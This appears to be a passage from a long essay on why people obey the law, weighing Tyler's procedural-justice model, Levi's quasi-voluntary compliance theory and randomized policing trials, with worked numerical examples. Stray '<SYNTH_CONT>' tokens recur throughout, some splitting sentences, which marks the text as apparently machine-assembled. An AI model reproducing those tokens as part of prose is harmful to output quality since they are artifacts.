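In a later study Tyler and Jeffrey Fagan interviewed 830 New Yorkers twice. People who had a fair encounter with the police between the interviews came to see the police as more legitimate, after the researchers allowed for their earlier opinions, and unfair encounters had the opposite effect. Whether the outcome was good or bad made little difference. The criminologist Wesley Skogan had argued that the police could gain little from good encounters, but a London study later supported Tyler on this point.

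The strongest statistical results come from a study in which Tyler and Yuen Huo interviewed 1,656 residents of Oakland and Los Angeles who had recently dealt with the police or the courts, and asked whether they had willingly accepted the decision. Procedural justice had a coefficient of 0.69, compared with 0.12 for the fairness of the outcome and 0.09 for whether the outcome favoured them. Together the three factors explained 69 per cent of the variation in acceptance. The pattern was much the same for white, Hispanic and African American respondents, and young men from minority groups cared about fair procedure as much as everyone else did.

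But when Tyler and Huo asked whether people had simply done what they were told, the coefficient for procedural justice fell to 0.13 and the variation explained fell to 3 per cent. Tyler takes the contrast as evidence that fairness matters most for willing acceptance. A sceptic would say that "the officer was fair" and "I willingly accepted his decision" are two ways of rating the same encounter favourably, so the answers naturally go together. Whether people complied is a separate question, and fairness explained little of the variation in their answers to it. In Tyler's defence, most people do what an officer tells them, which leaves little variation to explain.

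Field observation avoids some of these problems. The criminologist John McCluskey used observers' reports of police encounters in Indiana and Florida to study how people responded when officers told them to control themselves. Displays of force did little to make people comply with a first request. Later in the encounter, people were about twice as likely to refuse with each further step on a scale of coercion, and more likely to comply when the officer acted fairly. Officers presumably use more force on people who are already resisting, so some of the refusals may have caused the coercion. McCluskey also found that people complied more when an officer mentioned arrest. He attributed this to the legitimacy of an officer who appears to be acting within the law, but fear of arrest seems a simpler explanation.

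### The Australian drink-drivers

Most of these surveys depend on what people admit about their own behaviour. In Australia, Tyler, Sherman and colleagues used police records instead. They asked adults arrested for drink-driving how legitimate they thought the law was, then followed their records for two years. Tyler reports that the police rearrested 3.3 per cent of those who rated the law's legitimacy high and 15.6 per cent of those who rated it low.

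This is nearly a fivefold difference in recorded behaviour, and the researchers measured the attitude first, so the rearrests cannot have caused it. But the two groups already differed, and a difference such as heavy drinking could produce the same gap even if the law's legitimacy had no effect. For example, police might rearrest 30 per cent of heavy drinkers and 2 per cent of everyone else. If heavy drinkers made up 5 per cent of the respectful group and 49 per cent of the disrespectful one, the rearrest rates would be about 3.4 and 15.7 per cent, almost exactly what the researchers found. Heavy drinkers might well be more common in the disrespectful group because they resent being arrested repeatedly.

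The example works only if heavy drinkers are very unevenly distributed, so drinking alone is unlikely to explain the whole gap. But previous convictions, unemployment and youth could each explain some of it. Although the drivers went through different procedures after their arrests, the comparison groups them by their later views of the law, not by how officials treated them. Only a trial that randomly assigns fair treatment could rule out these other causes.

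### Why Tyler expects legitimacy to need less surveillance

Tyler's argument about surveillance depends on why people obey the law. A driver who keeps to the speed limit because of a camera may speed up once she has passed it. If she thinks the law is entitled to her obedience, she still has a reason to keep to the limit where there is no camera. Police who rely on threats must therefore keep returning to the same places. In his 2024 review, Tyler concludes that such an approach "must be maintained indefinitely" because it does nothing to build the belief in the law's legitimacy that could replace it.

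Tyler illustrates the problem with H. Laurence Ross's research on drink-driving. Publicity about a police crackdown reduced offences, but offending returned to its earlier level as the public learned that the real chance of detection was still low. In support of fair treatment, Tyler cites a 1997 study by Paternoster and others. People who felt that the police had treated them fairly were more likely to obey the law over the next six months, even though no officer was watching for most of that time. This study also groups people by how fairly treated they felt.

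Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, go further and argue that surveillance creates a need for more surveillance, because people who get used to obeying under threat lose whatever willingness to obey they had. If they are right, authorities should be careful about which method they try first. Tyler borrows a rule from Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's work on business regulation, that authorities should start by appealing to people's values and threaten only the minority who do not respond. He believes this order is safe because appealing to values does not weaken a later threat, whereas the reverse order may weaken the appeal.

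Another argument for fair treatment is that police can provide it even when resources are short. A force may have too few officers to solve most burglaries, but an officer can still listen to the victim and explain what will happen next. Tyler acknowledges that this approach requires police leaders to share decisions with the public, which those who believe they know best see as a drawback.

Tyler and Mentovich also admit that surveillance sometimes takes few resources. Smoke detectors and flight attendants can enforce a smoking ban on an aeroplane without relying much on passengers' sense of duty, whereas nobody can watch what people eat and drink at home. The size of any saving from relying on legitimacy therefore depends on how easy the behaviour is to see. Tyler's surveys measured attitudes and behaviour but not the resources either kind of control requires, so they do not test the predicted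 saving.

### Does a sense of obligation measure legitimacy?

These findings depend on how the surveys measure legitimacy, and Tyler describes three methods. Some researchers ask people about obligation, for example whether they should do what a police officer tells them to. Others ask about trust, such as whether judges are honest, or about how warmly people feel towards legal authorities.

The criminologists Anthony Bottoms and Justice Tankebe object to the survey question about obligation. People who say that you should do what the police tell you may believe in police authority, but they may also be afraid of the police or see no point in resisting what they cannot change. If so, researchers using such surveys will attribute obedience to legitimacy when it really comes from fear, which biases the comparison with deterrence.

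Bottoms and Tankebe would instead ask whether people think the police act lawfully, follow fair procedures, distribute their services fairly and do their job effectively. This changes the theory as well as the questionnaire, because Tyler treats fair procedure as a cause of legitimacy, not a component of it. If it is a component, we would expect people who think the police are fair to also think they are legitimate, so finding that they do adds little.

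In reply, Tyler notes that when a survey includes more than one of his measures, the answers usually correlate. People who express an obligation to obey also tend to express trust, which would be odd if most of them were merely frightened. The social scientist Jonathan Jackson, who has worked with Tyler, treats legitimacy as two connected states of mind: a felt duty to obey, and a belief that the authority shares one's sense of right and wrong. He and others have also written survey questions that measure a moral duty to obey separately from fear and from having no choice. On the definition of legitimacy, they argue that researchers should find out what makes people grant an authority the right to rule, rather than build the answer into the measure beforehand.

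The New York results give Tyler some further support. After controlling for other factors, people who thought they would probably be caught breaking the law scored no higher on legitimacy than people who did not. Legitimacy also predicted volunteering to help the police better than it predicted compliance, and fear does not explain volunteering well. But fear of punishment for a crime differs from fear of the police themselves, and the objection would be stronger in places where innocent people have reason to fear them.

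Fairness is hard to measure too. Thacher points out that in the New York study, a question about whether the police treat everyone equally counted towards procedural justice, while one about whether minorities receive worse service counted towards distributive justice. Few respondents probably noticed a difference. When Michael Reisig and colleagues tested the standard questions, some written for one concept turned out to belong with the other. After dropping the troublesome questions, they reproduced some of the usual findings, but not all. In their data, trust also mattered more than obligation for both compliance and cooperation.

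Robert Worden and Sarah McLean found a more awkward problem when they compared survey answers with video of the same encounters. People's accounts of their treatment were a poor guide to what the officers had done, and the outcome of the encounter affected people's trust far more than the officers' observed fairness did. A police chief can train officers to behave differently, but if people's impressions do not follow the officers' behaviour, the first link in Tyler's causal chain is weak.

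Results from outside the United States are mixed. In Ghana, Tankebe found that fair procedure shaped trust in the police, but that effectiveness mattered most for political trust. In a Slovenian prison, inmates who thought the staff were fair broke fewer rules, but perceived legitimacy did not appear to explain this. *Legitimacy versus morality*, a test of Tyler's model in China, compared four groups of laws and found that legitimacy had an inconsistent effect, while the perceived severity of punishment predicted compliance with all four. Moral judgement was again an important predictor, but the perceived chance of getting caught did not predict compliance, which fits poorly with Nagin's account as well as Tyler's.

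Hamilton suspected that the model might hold only in stable and reasonably prosperous democracies. Tyler noted that revolutionaries usually talk about who gets what and seldom about procedure. Hamilton wrote that people who are short of potatoes may not be satisfied for long with the chance to speak freely about them.

### Whether authorities should use the technique

Thacher argues that even if every step from fair treatment to obedience holds, this would not justify reforming the police around Tyler's findings. A technique that makes people obey good orders may also make them obey bad ones, and a survey of what people accept cannot show what they ought to accept.

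His main example is Garry McCarthy, who became Chicago's police superintendent in 2011 and embraced procedural justice. McCarthy taught officers to greet pedestrians respectfully, explain the reason for the stop and take them through each step. He called this "selling" the stop. Over his first two years, recorded street stops roughly tripled. The American Civil Liberties Union later examined the department's records and suggested that nearly half of the stops lacked a reason that would have made them lawful.

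The example is more troubling if Lind is right about why people value fair treatment. If a pedestrian takes courtesy as a sign that the officer has a good reason for stopping him, a department that trains its officers in courtesy while pressing them to make doubtful stops exploits his mistake. Thacher compares this with advertising and with interrogators who use sympathy to obtain confessions. Voice can also be merely for show, since in some training and experiments officers count as having given people a voice even if nothing those people say can affect the decision.

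Thacher finds the same problem in the New York questionnaire. The researchers counted it as a benefit of legitimacy when people agreed that the police should be free to fight crime by any means they see fit, and to search homes for stolen goods without asking a judge. Such answers show deference without limits, and a citizen who disagreed might understand the law better than one who agreed.

Tyler could fairly reply that he set out to explain why people obey, not to judge whether they should. He wrote in *Why People Obey the Law* that it was beyond the book's scope to judge whether people ought to be more or less satisfied with the authorities. He also recognises that legitimacy and morality can conflict, as when a government drafts people for a war they think unjust. This limit is reasonable for a psychologist, but it became less adequate in 2015, when a US presidential task force made procedural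 justice "the guiding principle" of police reform.

Thacher would rather the police paid more attention to when they use their powers. In Milwaukee the police chief also wanted many more traffic stops, but he told officers to give warnings instead of tickets and arrests wherever they could, because the city had found in its own surveys that outcomes affected how people felt about the police. In the late nineteenth century, federal agents enforcing the liquor tax in the southern mountains found that neighbours warned moonshiners of their approach and refused to testify. The historian Wilbur Miller concluded that the agents eventually won cooperation by pursuing only people who knowingly broke the law, showing clemency and seizing less property. Tyler's four elements of fair procedure do not cover these changes in what the agents demanded of people.

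## The conditional view: Levi's quasi-voluntary compliance

Deterrence theory and Tyler's account of legitimacy both mostly describe one person facing one authority, and neither gives much weight to what other people do. Many taxpayers, however, care whether their neighbours are paying, and the political scientist Margaret Levi made that concern central to her theory of compliance.

### Why a greedy ruler wants willing taxpayers

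Levi set out the theory in *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988), a study of taxation from republican Rome to modern Australia. She assumes that rulers are predatory, meaning they take as much revenue as they can, whether to build palaces or schools. Their bargaining power limits what they can take, so a king who depends on merchants for loans cannot tax them as he pleases. Transaction costs, which are the costs of negotiating a tax, finding out what people owe and making them pay, also limit revenue. A ruler's time horizon matters too, because taxing people heavily this year may leave less to take later.

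Suppose a king demands one coin a year from each of 100,000 households, and armed collectors cost him 40 per cent of what they bring in, leaving him 60,000 coins. If half the households paid willingly, at a collection cost of only 5 per cent, he would keep 47,500 coins from them and 30,000 from the rest, or 77,500 in all. Their willingness is worth 17,500 coins a year to him even if he cares nothing for their welfare. If he could win it by spending 50,000 coins on an honest tax service, he would recover the money in about three years. A king who expected to be overthrown before then would have no financial reason to spend it.

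A majority can also be the predator. *A predatory democracy?*, an essay on taxation in classical Athens, argues that bargaining between politicians and the poor majority produced predatory rule there, and that the Athenians chose and organized their taxes in ways that kept transaction costs down.

According to *Rational legitimacy* (Indriðason and Kristinsson, 2018), Levi's theory holds that rulers can obtain compliance more cheaply through coercion, ideology or quasi-voluntary compliance. Coercion can be expensive, and ideology relies on motives that are hard to fit into a rational choice model, so Levi's main contribution concerns quasi-voluntary compliance.

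### Punishing some people to reassure others

Quasi-voluntary compliance means obeying a legal demand out of confidence in government and a sense of obligation, while the government keeps sanctions for those who disobey. Compliance is voluntary in that taxpayers choose to pay, but only quasi-voluntary because those who refuse face coercion "if they are caught". Levi, in *Why We Need a New Theory of Government* (2006), says that it depends on people's confidence that they are getting something in return and that the government holds everyone else to the same obligations.

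Besides deterring people who would otherwise evade, punishment therefore assures willing payers that nobody is exploiting them. A free rider takes the benefits of others' compliance without complying. Levi (1996), in *A State of Trust*, observes that people who choose not to be free riders are "eager not to become suckers".

In the earlier inequality for the driver, *e* + *d* > *b*, punishment works by raising *e*, her own expected penalty. Levi makes *d*, her sense of duty, depend partly on what other people do. Punishing a tax evader can then raise *d* for a neighbour who never thought of evading.

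Imagine a town with 1,000 taxpayers. Of these, 200 always pay, 600 pay only if at least 90 per cent of the town pays, and 200 pay only if somebody forces them. Without enforcement, the most the town could collect is 800 payments, or 80 per cent. That does not satisfy the 600, so they keep their money and payment falls to 200. If the tax office forces 150 of the last group to pay, the total can reach

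200 + 600 + 150 = 950.

This is 95 per cent, enough for the 600 to pay as well. The office has secured 750 extra payments by coercing 150 people. If the 600 had cared only about their own risk of punishment, coercing those 150 people would have brought in only 150 payments.

Such a system can also collapse suddenly. The office needs to force at least 100 people to pay. If it forces only 99, at most 899 people will pay, so the 600 stop paying and the town collects only 299 payments. A small error in judging what people expect has the same effect. If the 600 wanted 96 per cent of the town to pay, forcing 150 people would secure only 150 extra payments. Indriðason and Kristinsson warn that thresholds like these are hard to predict, and cite the sociologist Mark Granovetter's finding that they may depend on minor differences between cases.

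The 600 also have to expect one another to pay. If each of them expects the rest to hold back, he counts only 350 payers and holds back too, which makes the expectation come true. The tax office must therefore make its enforcement visible to people it does not intend to punish. Restoring compliance could be much harder than preventing its collapse. If the 600 judged by last year's figures, the office would have to force 700 people to pay, bringing compliance to 90 per cent, before any of the 600 paid willingly again.

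Levi describes a worse spiral in states that fail. When a government cannot collect enough tax to pay its officials, they have a reason to take their "salaries" from citizens, often by force. Citizens then arm themselves against the government.

### Australia's tax revolts

*Of Rule and Revenue* includes a case study of the Australian income tax. According to the Australian Institute of Criminology (2020), tax avoidance schemes became widespread there only in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Wage earners had little opportunity to use them, because employers withheld estimated tax from their pay. In the 1970s workers protested against a system that let the well-off evade so easily. Levi reports that evidence of considerable evasion undermined compliance and set off tax revolts. To restore consent, Prime Minister Robert Hawke held what amounted to a small constitutional convention, at which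 government and citizens renegotiated tax policy.

The workers' anger is good evidence for part of the theory. Weak enforcement against the rich did not change a wage earner's own chance of evading, so deterrence theory does not explain why he should mind. But withholding also forced him to keep paying, so his protest does not show that resentment leads people to stop paying. People who could evade may have begun to do so because they resented paying for others, or because they had learned that evasion was easy and safe, as deterrence theory would predict.

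The political theorist John Dryzek, whom Indriðason and Kristinsson quote, complained that Levi gathered evidence for her theory instead of specifying what would refute it and looking for that. This is a fair complaint about historical cases in general, because a historian who knows that a tax revolt happened can usually find some earlier unfairness to explain it.

Levi has cited Marcelo Bergman's argument that Chileans evade less tax than Argentines because Chile's tax administration is strong enough to deter evaders. But according to one reviewer, Bergman's later book on Latin America argues that deep-seated cultural norms explain tax behaviour better than the capacity of tax agencies or the severity of penalties. In the model town, such norms would mean that more people always pay, or that people pay at a lower threshold. Levi's account could accommodate both possibilities, but the tax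 office would then explain less of the town's compliance.

### Conscription in Canada

In *Consent, Dissent and Patriotism* (1997), Levi turned from taxes to military service, where governments ask for much more. She calls the willingness to volunteer "contingent consent" because it depends on government being trustworthy and others doing their share. She compared six countries, and the clearest contrast was within Canada.

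By the spring of 1917, according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, more than 30,000 Canadians had died in Europe and volunteering was slowing. English-speaking Canadians had volunteered in high numbers, but very few French speakers had. When the government imposed conscription over French-speaking opposition, some French Canadians evaded the draft or deserted. English speakers were furious that French speakers were not doing their share, as conditional compliers would be.

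Levi attributes the refusal mainly to distrust. French speakers believed that the federal government had broken its promises of bilingual education and respect for their language. They worried that officers would give orders only in English, which some recruits could not understand. Many also thought conscription violated a constitutional understanding that the government could consider it only if Canada were invaded. As a permanent minority, they expected to lose any vote that divided the country by language, and they had no veto.

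Levi (1997), in *Giving and Refusing Consent*, contrasts French Canadians with two other groups who had reason to feel badly served. Black Americans volunteered in disproportionate numbers for Vietnam, as the Irish did for the British army in the nineteenth century. The popular explanation is that poor and unemployed young men are more likely to enlist. The comparison suggests that discrimination alone does not explain why French Canadians stayed at home. It is also a difficulty for Levi's account, because these volunteers seem to have served governments they had little reason to trust. Poverty may have mattered more than trust for them.

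The Canadian contrast has other explanations as well. English speakers generally had closer ties to Britain, and so more reason to regard the war as their own. The historian Desmond Morton, quoted in A City Goes to War's *1917 Election*, points out that plenty of other Canadians also resisted the recruiting appeals, but that many British Canadians came to see French-Canadian resistance as enough to explain any shortage of men.

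Levi tries to distinguish principled refusal from laziness or self-interest by reading statements from the time, such as newspaper editorials and sermons. These sources show that French speakers shared a grievance, but not how many young men would have enlisted without it, since anyone had an obvious reason to stay out of the trenches.

### Levi's three conditions

In Levi's 2019 chapter, the conditions under which people comply depend on what they believe about the government. If they think it neither trustworthy nor legitimate, they comply only under coercion. If they think it trustworthy, they comply as long as they believe it will make free riders comply. If they think it both trustworthy and legitimate, they comply without coercion or assurance that others will comply.

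This resembles the model town, except that people can now change groups. Suppose a treasury scandal makes 60 of the 600 conditional payers pay only when forced. The tax office still forces 150 people to pay, but the total can now reach only 890. The remaining 540 conditional payers then stop, and the total drops to 350. The town loses 600 payments, although the scandal changed the opinions of only 60 people.

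The conditions overlap. Elsewhere in the chapter, Levi says that one mark of a trustworthy government is evidence that it can and will punish free riders. Anyone who believes the government is trustworthy would then already have the assurance that the second condition requires. The best way to keep the conditions distinct is to suppose that belief in legitimacy makes people more patient. They would keep paying for a while even if evaders went unpunished, whereas people who merely trusted the government would not.

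We cannot tell from a tax receipt which condition applied. Levi calls the difficulty of varying the conditions to see how citizens respond "overwhelming", though she hopes a clever researcher may find a way.

### The Afrobarometer study

Surveys are a more practical way to study these beliefs. *Conceptualizing Legitimacy, Measuring Legitimating Beliefs* (Levi, Sacks and Tyler, 2009) used the 2005 round of Afrobarometer, a survey of 23,151 people in 18 African countries. Respondents said whether they agreed that the tax department always has the right to make people pay taxes, and answered similar questions about the courts and the police. An average respondent had a 74 per cent chance of accepting the tax department's authority, compared with 78 per cent for the courts and 82 per cent for the police.

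The table shows how many percentage points higher that chance was for people with the most favourable view of government than for those with the least favourable, other things being equal.

| View of government | Tax department | Courts | Police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative competence | 16 | 20 | 16 |
| Procedural justice | 11 | 6.2 | 7.9 |
| Government performance | 2.9 | 2.4 | 0.6 |

Levi and colleagues conclude that competence matters most. But their measure of competence combines the beliefs that few officials are corrupt, that the state would enforce the law against an ordinary citizen, and that it would enforce the law against a top official. Their measure of procedural justice combines only two beliefs, that the government treats citizens fairly and that it treats the respondent's own ethnic group fairly. Changing three beliefs at once gives competence an advantage over procedural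 justice, where only two change. Individually, the fairness beliefs were about as closely connected with accepting taxes as the competence beliefs. The measure of government performance was also crude, since it used a single question about whether anyone in the household had gone without enough food in the past year.

The belief about top officials is especially useful for testing Levi's theory because deterrence gives ordinary taxpayers no reason to care whether a government minister is prosecuted. People who thought the state would pursue a top official for unpaid tax were more likely to accept the tax department's authority, even after the analysis allowed for whether they thought the state would pursue ordinary citizens. The coefficient implies that this belief would raise a 74 per cent chance of acceptance to about 78 per cent. The difference is modest, and people who like their government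 may answer every question about it favourably. Still, the result is what we would expect if punishing powerful people reassures everyone else.

The survey by Levi and colleagues measured whether people accepted the state's right to collect taxes, which Levi later treated as a sign of willingness to comply. It didn't measure whether they paid. Acceptance and payment can differ because people who accept that right can still hide income, and employers may withhold tax from people who reject it.

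This matters for Levi's "virtuous circle". People come to believe that a trustworthy government is legitimate, that belief increases compliance, and the extra revenue lets the government provide more services and win more support. Levi wrote in 2019 that the study found evidence that such a circle can exist. However, the survey measured only how people's views of government relate to their acceptance of its authority, at one point in time. It cannot show that acceptance increased payment, or that payment improved services.

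### Trustworthy but not legitimate

Levi came to think that she had paid too little attention to how governments justify themselves. She now holds that trustworthiness may be necessary for legitimacy but is not sufficient. People may agree that a government keeps its promises, follows fair processes and delivers services, yet deny that its leaders should hold power or that its policies are right. Her examples include Britain after the Brexit vote and the United States under Donald Trump. Both states still functioned well by objective standards, but many citizens questioned how their governments had made decisions or come to power.

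Levi and John Ahlquist found a similar distinction in American and Australian trade unions. A union that wins higher wages can expect its members to follow ordinary instructions. Some dockworkers' unions asked for much more, and their members risked their pay, their jobs and even jail for strangers by refusing to load cargo in protest against Japan's invasion of Manchuria in the 1930s and apartheid in the 1980s. Leaders were more likely to get this kind of sacrifice where members voted directly on officers and contracts and openly debated what to do. Almost everyone went along with the decision, including people who had disagreed with it.

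Good services don't automatically produce trust. Levi cites research in which rural people with bad services often trusted their government more than people with fairly good ones, apparently because they had expected less. Evidence from the pandemic also gave her theory mixed support. Levi (2022) reports in *Trustworthy Government* that people who had more confidence in government agencies were generally more likely to follow health recommendations. But unvaccinated Americans who were asked for their reasons cited distrust of institutions much less often than worries about risk.

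Trustworthiness is probably not necessary for legitimacy. In Yuendumu, an Aboriginal community in central Australia, grandmothers started a night watch to stop children sniffing glue after the government failed to stop them. Levi says the grandmothers lacked confidence in the state's ability to help but did not seem to think it illegitimate. She also allows that monarchies and theocracies may have claims to legitimacy even when they provide poor services. Her view is easier to defend for democracies, which usually justify themselves partly by what they do for citizens.

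### Does the theory add anything to deterrence?

A sceptic could say that Levi has restated deterrence in friendlier language. In the model town, most payments stop when enforcement stops, and the tax office gets them back by forcing people to pay. Someone who looked only at the totals might conclude that people paid only out of fear.

But a person with only Becker's motives would never be one of the 600. Her payment changes the town's total by 0.1 per cent, so if she can evade safely, she gains by doing so however many others pay. Indriðason and Kristinsson likewise point out that even people who agree that a tax system is in everyone's interest each have a reason to free ride. The 600 must therefore want something besides money, such as to contribute fairly without being exploited. Levi's theory depends on this motive, which deterrence theory leaves out.

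It also differs somewhat from perceived legitimacy in Tyler's sense. Someone who thinks an authority is entitled to decide should obey even when other people don't, whereas the 600 have set conditions for obeying. The political scientist John Scholz, who extended Levi's idea of contingent compliance to income tax, called his book manuscript *Neither Fear nor Duty* and treated taxpaying as a kind of contract. In 1996 Levi argued that people trust officials mainly when those officials have incentives to keep their word, and she contrasted this with Tyler's emphasis on social bonds. Her later insistence on shared values brings her closer to Tyler, but only for people who meet her third condition.

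Whether the 600 pay voluntarily depends partly on how we define "voluntary". The chapter *What Is Intrinsic Compliance Motivation?* avoids the problem of mixed motives by counting any compliance without state coercion as voluntary. The state does not coerce the 600, but they would not pay unless it coerced others.

Levi's theory predicts, as ordinary deterrence theory does not, that some people will comply more when enforcement against others increases, even if their own risk of being caught stays the same. This is hard to test with ordinary audits. Plumbers who hear that the tax office has caught another plumber may be reassured that cheats get caught, but they also learn that the office is auditing plumbers. A better test would increase audits of large companies alone and make sure that plumbers knew their own risk had not changed. If Levi is right, some plumbers would then declare more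 income, whereas deterrence theory predicts that they would declare the same amount as before.

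## Does fair treatment cause people to obey the law?

Tyler's surveys link fair treatment to perceived legitimacy, and legitimacy to compliance. Nagin and the criminologist Cody Telep objected in a 2017 essay that nobody had shown either link to be causal. In *Procedural justice and legal compliance* (2020), they reviewed the research published since then and reached much the same conclusion.

The causes could run backwards, if people who already respect the police judge officers more kindly and people who break the law excuse themselves by calling the police unfair. A third factor could also shape both opinions and behaviour. Nagin and Telep think people's views of the police come from a lifetime of family, neighbourhood, culture and history, and those influences could easily affect whether they break the law as well. Suppose a strict upbringing has a correlation of 0.6 with thinking the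 police are fair and of 0.6 with obeying the law. It would then produce a correlation of

0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36

between fairness and obedience, even if neither had any effect on the other. That is about the size of the link between fairness and legitimacy in Tyler's New York survey.

Tyler replied in 2017 and largely agreed that the field had too few experiments. Nagin and Telep answered that his reply missed their main point, which was about how people form opinions of the police, not about research methods. If those opinions take a lifetime to form, one polite traffic stop should not change them much.

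### A test of reverse causation

Trinkner and colleagues (2019), in *Turning the corner on procedural justice theory*, looked for signs that the causation runs the other way. Nearly 400 young people from a long-running survey in New Hampshire read a story about Edward, who asks the police for a permit to play music in a park. They had reported their opinion of the police and their own offences about 31, 17 and 1 months earlier. The officer in the story always refuses, but in some versions he listens to Edward's reasons first, and in others he cuts him off. The versions also differ in whether the police always enforce the rule or gave Edward's friend a permit because the friend's parents know an officer.

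Earlier opinions of the police did not predict how fair this officer seemed, which is evidence against the idea that people see fairness mainly where they expect it. The standardized coefficient was between −0.01 and 0.03, compared with almost 0.5 for whether the officer listened and 0.39 for whether the rule applied to everyone. In two of the three surveys, young people who had broken more laws rated the officer as slightly less fair. But earlier opinions did predict whether participants thought the officer was a legitimate authority, even when they had given those opinions almost three years before.

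This supports Tyler, though the test was a rather easy one. Readers who are told that an officer interrupted Edward have little to interpret. A driver at a real traffic stop has to decide whether an officer is being brisk or rude, and an existing opinion has more influence on that judgment. Trinkner and colleagues also acknowledge that the experiment could not test whether fair treatment makes anyone obey the law.

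### Scripted fairness at the roadside

To test whether fair treatment causes people to obey the law, researchers have to change how officers treat people in real encounters. *Procedural justice, routine encounters and citizen perceptions of police* (Mazerolle, Bennett and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment that did this in Queensland, Australia, where the police stop large numbers of drivers for random breath tests. The researchers randomly assigned 60 breath-testing operations to run either as usual or with a script based on Tyler's four elements of fair procedure.

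The usual stop left plenty of room for improvement. It lasted about 20 seconds and consisted of little more than instructions for blowing into the breathalyser, according to *Shaping Citizen Perceptions of Police Legitimacy*, an analysis of the trial by Mazerolle, Antrobus and colleagues, including Tyler. Officers with the script greeted drivers, told them about deaths on the roads, explained the operation and invited questions. They then handed over a newsletter and thanked drivers for something they were doing right, such as wearing a seatbelt.

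Drivers took a questionnaire home and posted it back. Those who had heard the script were 1.24 times more likely to say that their views on drinking and driving had changed. They also reported slightly more satisfaction with the police (Cohen's *d* = 0.18) and slightly more compliance during the stop (*d* = 0.07). Cohen's *d* is the gap between two groups' averages in standard deviations, and by convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. A *d* of 0.07 means that the average driver who heard the script scored higher than about 53 per cent of the drivers who did not, compared with 50 per cent if there were no difference between the groups.

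The study also measured compliance only by drivers' own reports of whether they did as they were told at a roadblock full of police cars, where few people refuse. The questionnaires could not show whether anyone drove drunk less often afterwards. Fair treatment might not explain the change in drivers' views either, because officers also told them about road deaths, and that information alone might have persuaded them.

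MacQueen and Bradford (2015), in *Enhancing public trust and police legitimacy during road traffic encounters*, tried to repeat the trial in Scotland during the police's Christmas road safety campaign of 2013, but could not copy it exactly. Scottish police may not breath-test drivers at random, so officers stopped people for many reasons, including poor driving and worn tyres, and the stops varied a lot. Officers also objected to reading from a script, so the researchers gave them key messages to work into each conversation and a leaflet to hand out. The researchers arranged Scotland's 20 road policing units in matched pairs and randomly chose one unit in each pair to use the messages.

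The measure of success was a difference between two changes:

(after − before, in units using the messages) − (after − before, in the other units).

Drivers' ratings of the stop's fairness and their own satisfaction rose in the units that carried on as usual but not in the units using the messages, so the estimated effect of the messages was negative. The gap was significant only at the 10 per cent level, meaning chance alone would produce one at least as large about one time in ten. The messages had no significant effect on general trust in the police or on perceived legitimacy.

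Before the trial, MacQueen and Bradford watched Scottish officers at work and found that many already explained the stop, reassured nervous drivers and tried to build rapport. The messages therefore added little, and at least 80 per cent of drivers gave favourable answers to every question about the stop, so ratings had little room to rise. MacQueen and Bradford concluded that the police cannot improve public opinion just by adding fair phrases to what they already do. This seems right. Because many officers already treated drivers fairly, the trial compared two kinds of fair treatment more than it compared fair treatment with unfair. The result is also uncertain because only 816 of 12,431 drivers returned the questionnaire, and two units that were not using the messages supplied 39 per cent of the replies.

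Sahin, Braga and colleagues (2017), in *The Impact of Procedurally-Just Policing on Citizen Perceptions of Police*, ran a third trial with drivers stopped for speeding in the Turkish city of Adana. They interviewed drivers after the stop instead of surveying them by mail. Drivers whose officers followed a script for fair treatment rated their treatment as fairer. But scripted stops generally take longer, and the extra time could explain some of the difference in ratings.

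### The three-city trial

The most informative trial so far, *Reforming the police through procedural justice training* (Weisburd, Telep and colleagues, 2022), measured crime as well as attitudes. It covered 120 crime hot spots, each a single residential street segment, in Tucson, Houston, and Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers matched 28 patrol officers in pairs and randomly chose one from each pair for 40 hours of training in fair treatment, including role play. The other officers had half a day on hot-spot tactics. For nine months, the officers trained in fair treatment patrolled a randomly chosen half of the hot spots, and the others patrolled the rest. Both groups spent similar amounts of time on their streets.

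Observers who did not know which officers had taken the course rode along on 129 shifts and scored how the officers treated people. Interviewers went door to door before and after the nine months, except in Houston, where the pandemic forced them to do the second round by telephone. The table compares the trained officers and their streets with the others.

| Outcome | Difference | Statistically significant? |
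|---|---|---|
| Officers' fairness, as scored by observers | *d* = 0.39 | Yes |
| Officers' disrespect, as scored by observers | *d* = −0.51 | Yes |
| Arrests by the officers | Down more than 60% | Yes |
| Residents' belief that police harass people on their street | *d* = −0.47 | Yes |
| Residents' belief that police use too much force | *d* = −0.34 | Yes |
| Residents' view of how fairly police treat people | *d* = 0.10 | No |
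| Perceived legitimacy of police on the street | *d* = −0.11 | No |
| Perceived legitimacy of police in the city | *d* = 0.11 | No |
| Recorded crime incidents | Down 14% | Yes |
| Calls from the public about crime | Down 9% | No |

Officers became fairer and recorded crime fell, but the attitudes that connect the two in Tyler's model barely changed. Weisburd and colleagues accept that their findings do not support the model. The trial does not confirm that the benefit came through legitimacy, but it is a good reason to train officers this way, since the trained group arrested far fewer people and crime on their streets did not rise.

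Untrained officers still answered emergency calls on these streets and supplied up to half of the police time there, which would have diluted any effect on residents' opinions. But dilution can't be the whole explanation, because residents of the same streets did notice less harassment. A better defence of the model is that the interviewers spoke to residents, while many of the people who commit crimes on a street may live elsewhere. Those people's opinion of the police could have improved without anyone recording it.

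Roughly two-thirds of the difference in crime during the nine-month trial reflects a rise on the comparison streets, although seasonal changes in crime make this estimate approximate. In the six months before the trial, both groups of streets averaged 18.4 recorded incidents, which is equivalent to about 27.6 in nine months. During the trial, the streets with trained officers averaged 26.1 and the comparison streets 30.6. In the six months after the trial, the difference shrank to 10 per cent and was no longer significant.

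Part of the gap may come from how crimes are recorded. An officer who makes an arrest usually has to record a crime, so the group that made fewer arrests would record fewer crimes even if the same number took place. Weisburd and colleagues reply that the fall was larger than average in Cambridge, where officers in both groups arrested few people. This supports their case, but calls from the public, which do not depend on arrests, fell by less, and that fall could be due to chance.

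If crime really did fall, the reason might be that residents told friendly officers more about what was happening on the street, or that fewer encounters turned into fights. The legitimacy route looks too weak to explain it. The researchers designed the trial to detect effects of about 0.2 standard deviations. Suppose legitimacy rose by that much and the survey missed it. If Tyler's New York coefficient of 0.13 applies, compliance would then improve by

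0.2 × 0.13 = 0.026

standard deviations. It is hard to see how such a small change could prevent one crime in seven.

### From training to conduct

Tyler's model and the reforms based on it depend on training changing how officers behave, officers' behaviour changing people's attitudes, and those attitudes changing whether people obey the law. The evidence is strongest that training changes officers' behaviour.

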